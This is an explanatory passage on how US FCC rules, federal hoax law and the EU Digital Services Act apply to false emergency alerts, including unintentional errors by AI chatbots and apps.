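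The FCC can fine companies for misusing emergency alert tones without proving that anyone was harmed. It fined Viacom $1,120,000 and ESPN $280,000 over a promotion for the film *Olympus Has Fallen* that used the tones. The rule doesn't cover a social media post that orders a town to evacuate without using the tones.

Other rules depend more on what the sender knew:

| US rule | Whom it binds | What breaks it | Does it cover an honest model error? |
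|---|---|---|---|
| False alert signals | Anyone who transmits them | Alert tones without a real emergency or other permitted use | Possibly, if a model invented the emergency |
| False distress signals | Anyone in the US | Knowingly sending one | No |
| Broadcast hoaxes | Licensed broadcasters | Knowingly reporting a false crime or catastrophe that foreseeably and actually causes substantial public harm | No |
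| Reporting false alerts | Broadcasters, cable companies and others in the broadcast alert system | Failing to tell the FCC within 24 hours of discovering that they sent one | Yes |

Under the broadcast hoax rule, diverting police or other emergency staff from their duties counts as public harm. The ban on false distress signals is older than that rule. In 1991 the FCC used the ban against a St. Louis radio station that had announced a nuclear attack, even though the station had played an ordinary bleep instead of the real alert tone.

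A federal criminal law also covers hoaxes about bombings, terrorism and some other serious crimes, though it may not cover an invented hurricane. Convicted offenders may have to repay the cost of the emergency response. The law requires an intent to convey false or misleading information, so it doesn't cover honest mistakes.

These rules don't cover most unintentional errors by models. If a county's alert about a real fire names the wrong town, the tones are still lawful because the emergency is real. A chatbot's false all-clear or a crime app's invented shooting normally involves no official tones and no intent to deceive, so the alert rules wouldn't apply, though negligence or consumer protection law might still apply to the company.

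The European Union's Digital Services Act regulates platforms rather than individual messages. It lets the European Commission require very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to respond to a crisis. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, this can include changing recommendation systems, promoting official information and working with trusted organisations that report harmful posts. The power depends on whether a service contributes to a serious threat, not on anyone's intent, so it could also apply to unintentional errors by a chatbot, such as Grok, that is built into a large social network.

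It is poorly suited to most emergency alerts, though. The act defines a crisis as a serious threat to public security or health in the EU or a significant part of it. A flash flood in one valley would probably be too local to qualify, and it would almost certainly be over before the Commission adopted a decision. Even in a crisis that qualifies, the platform chooses its own measures.
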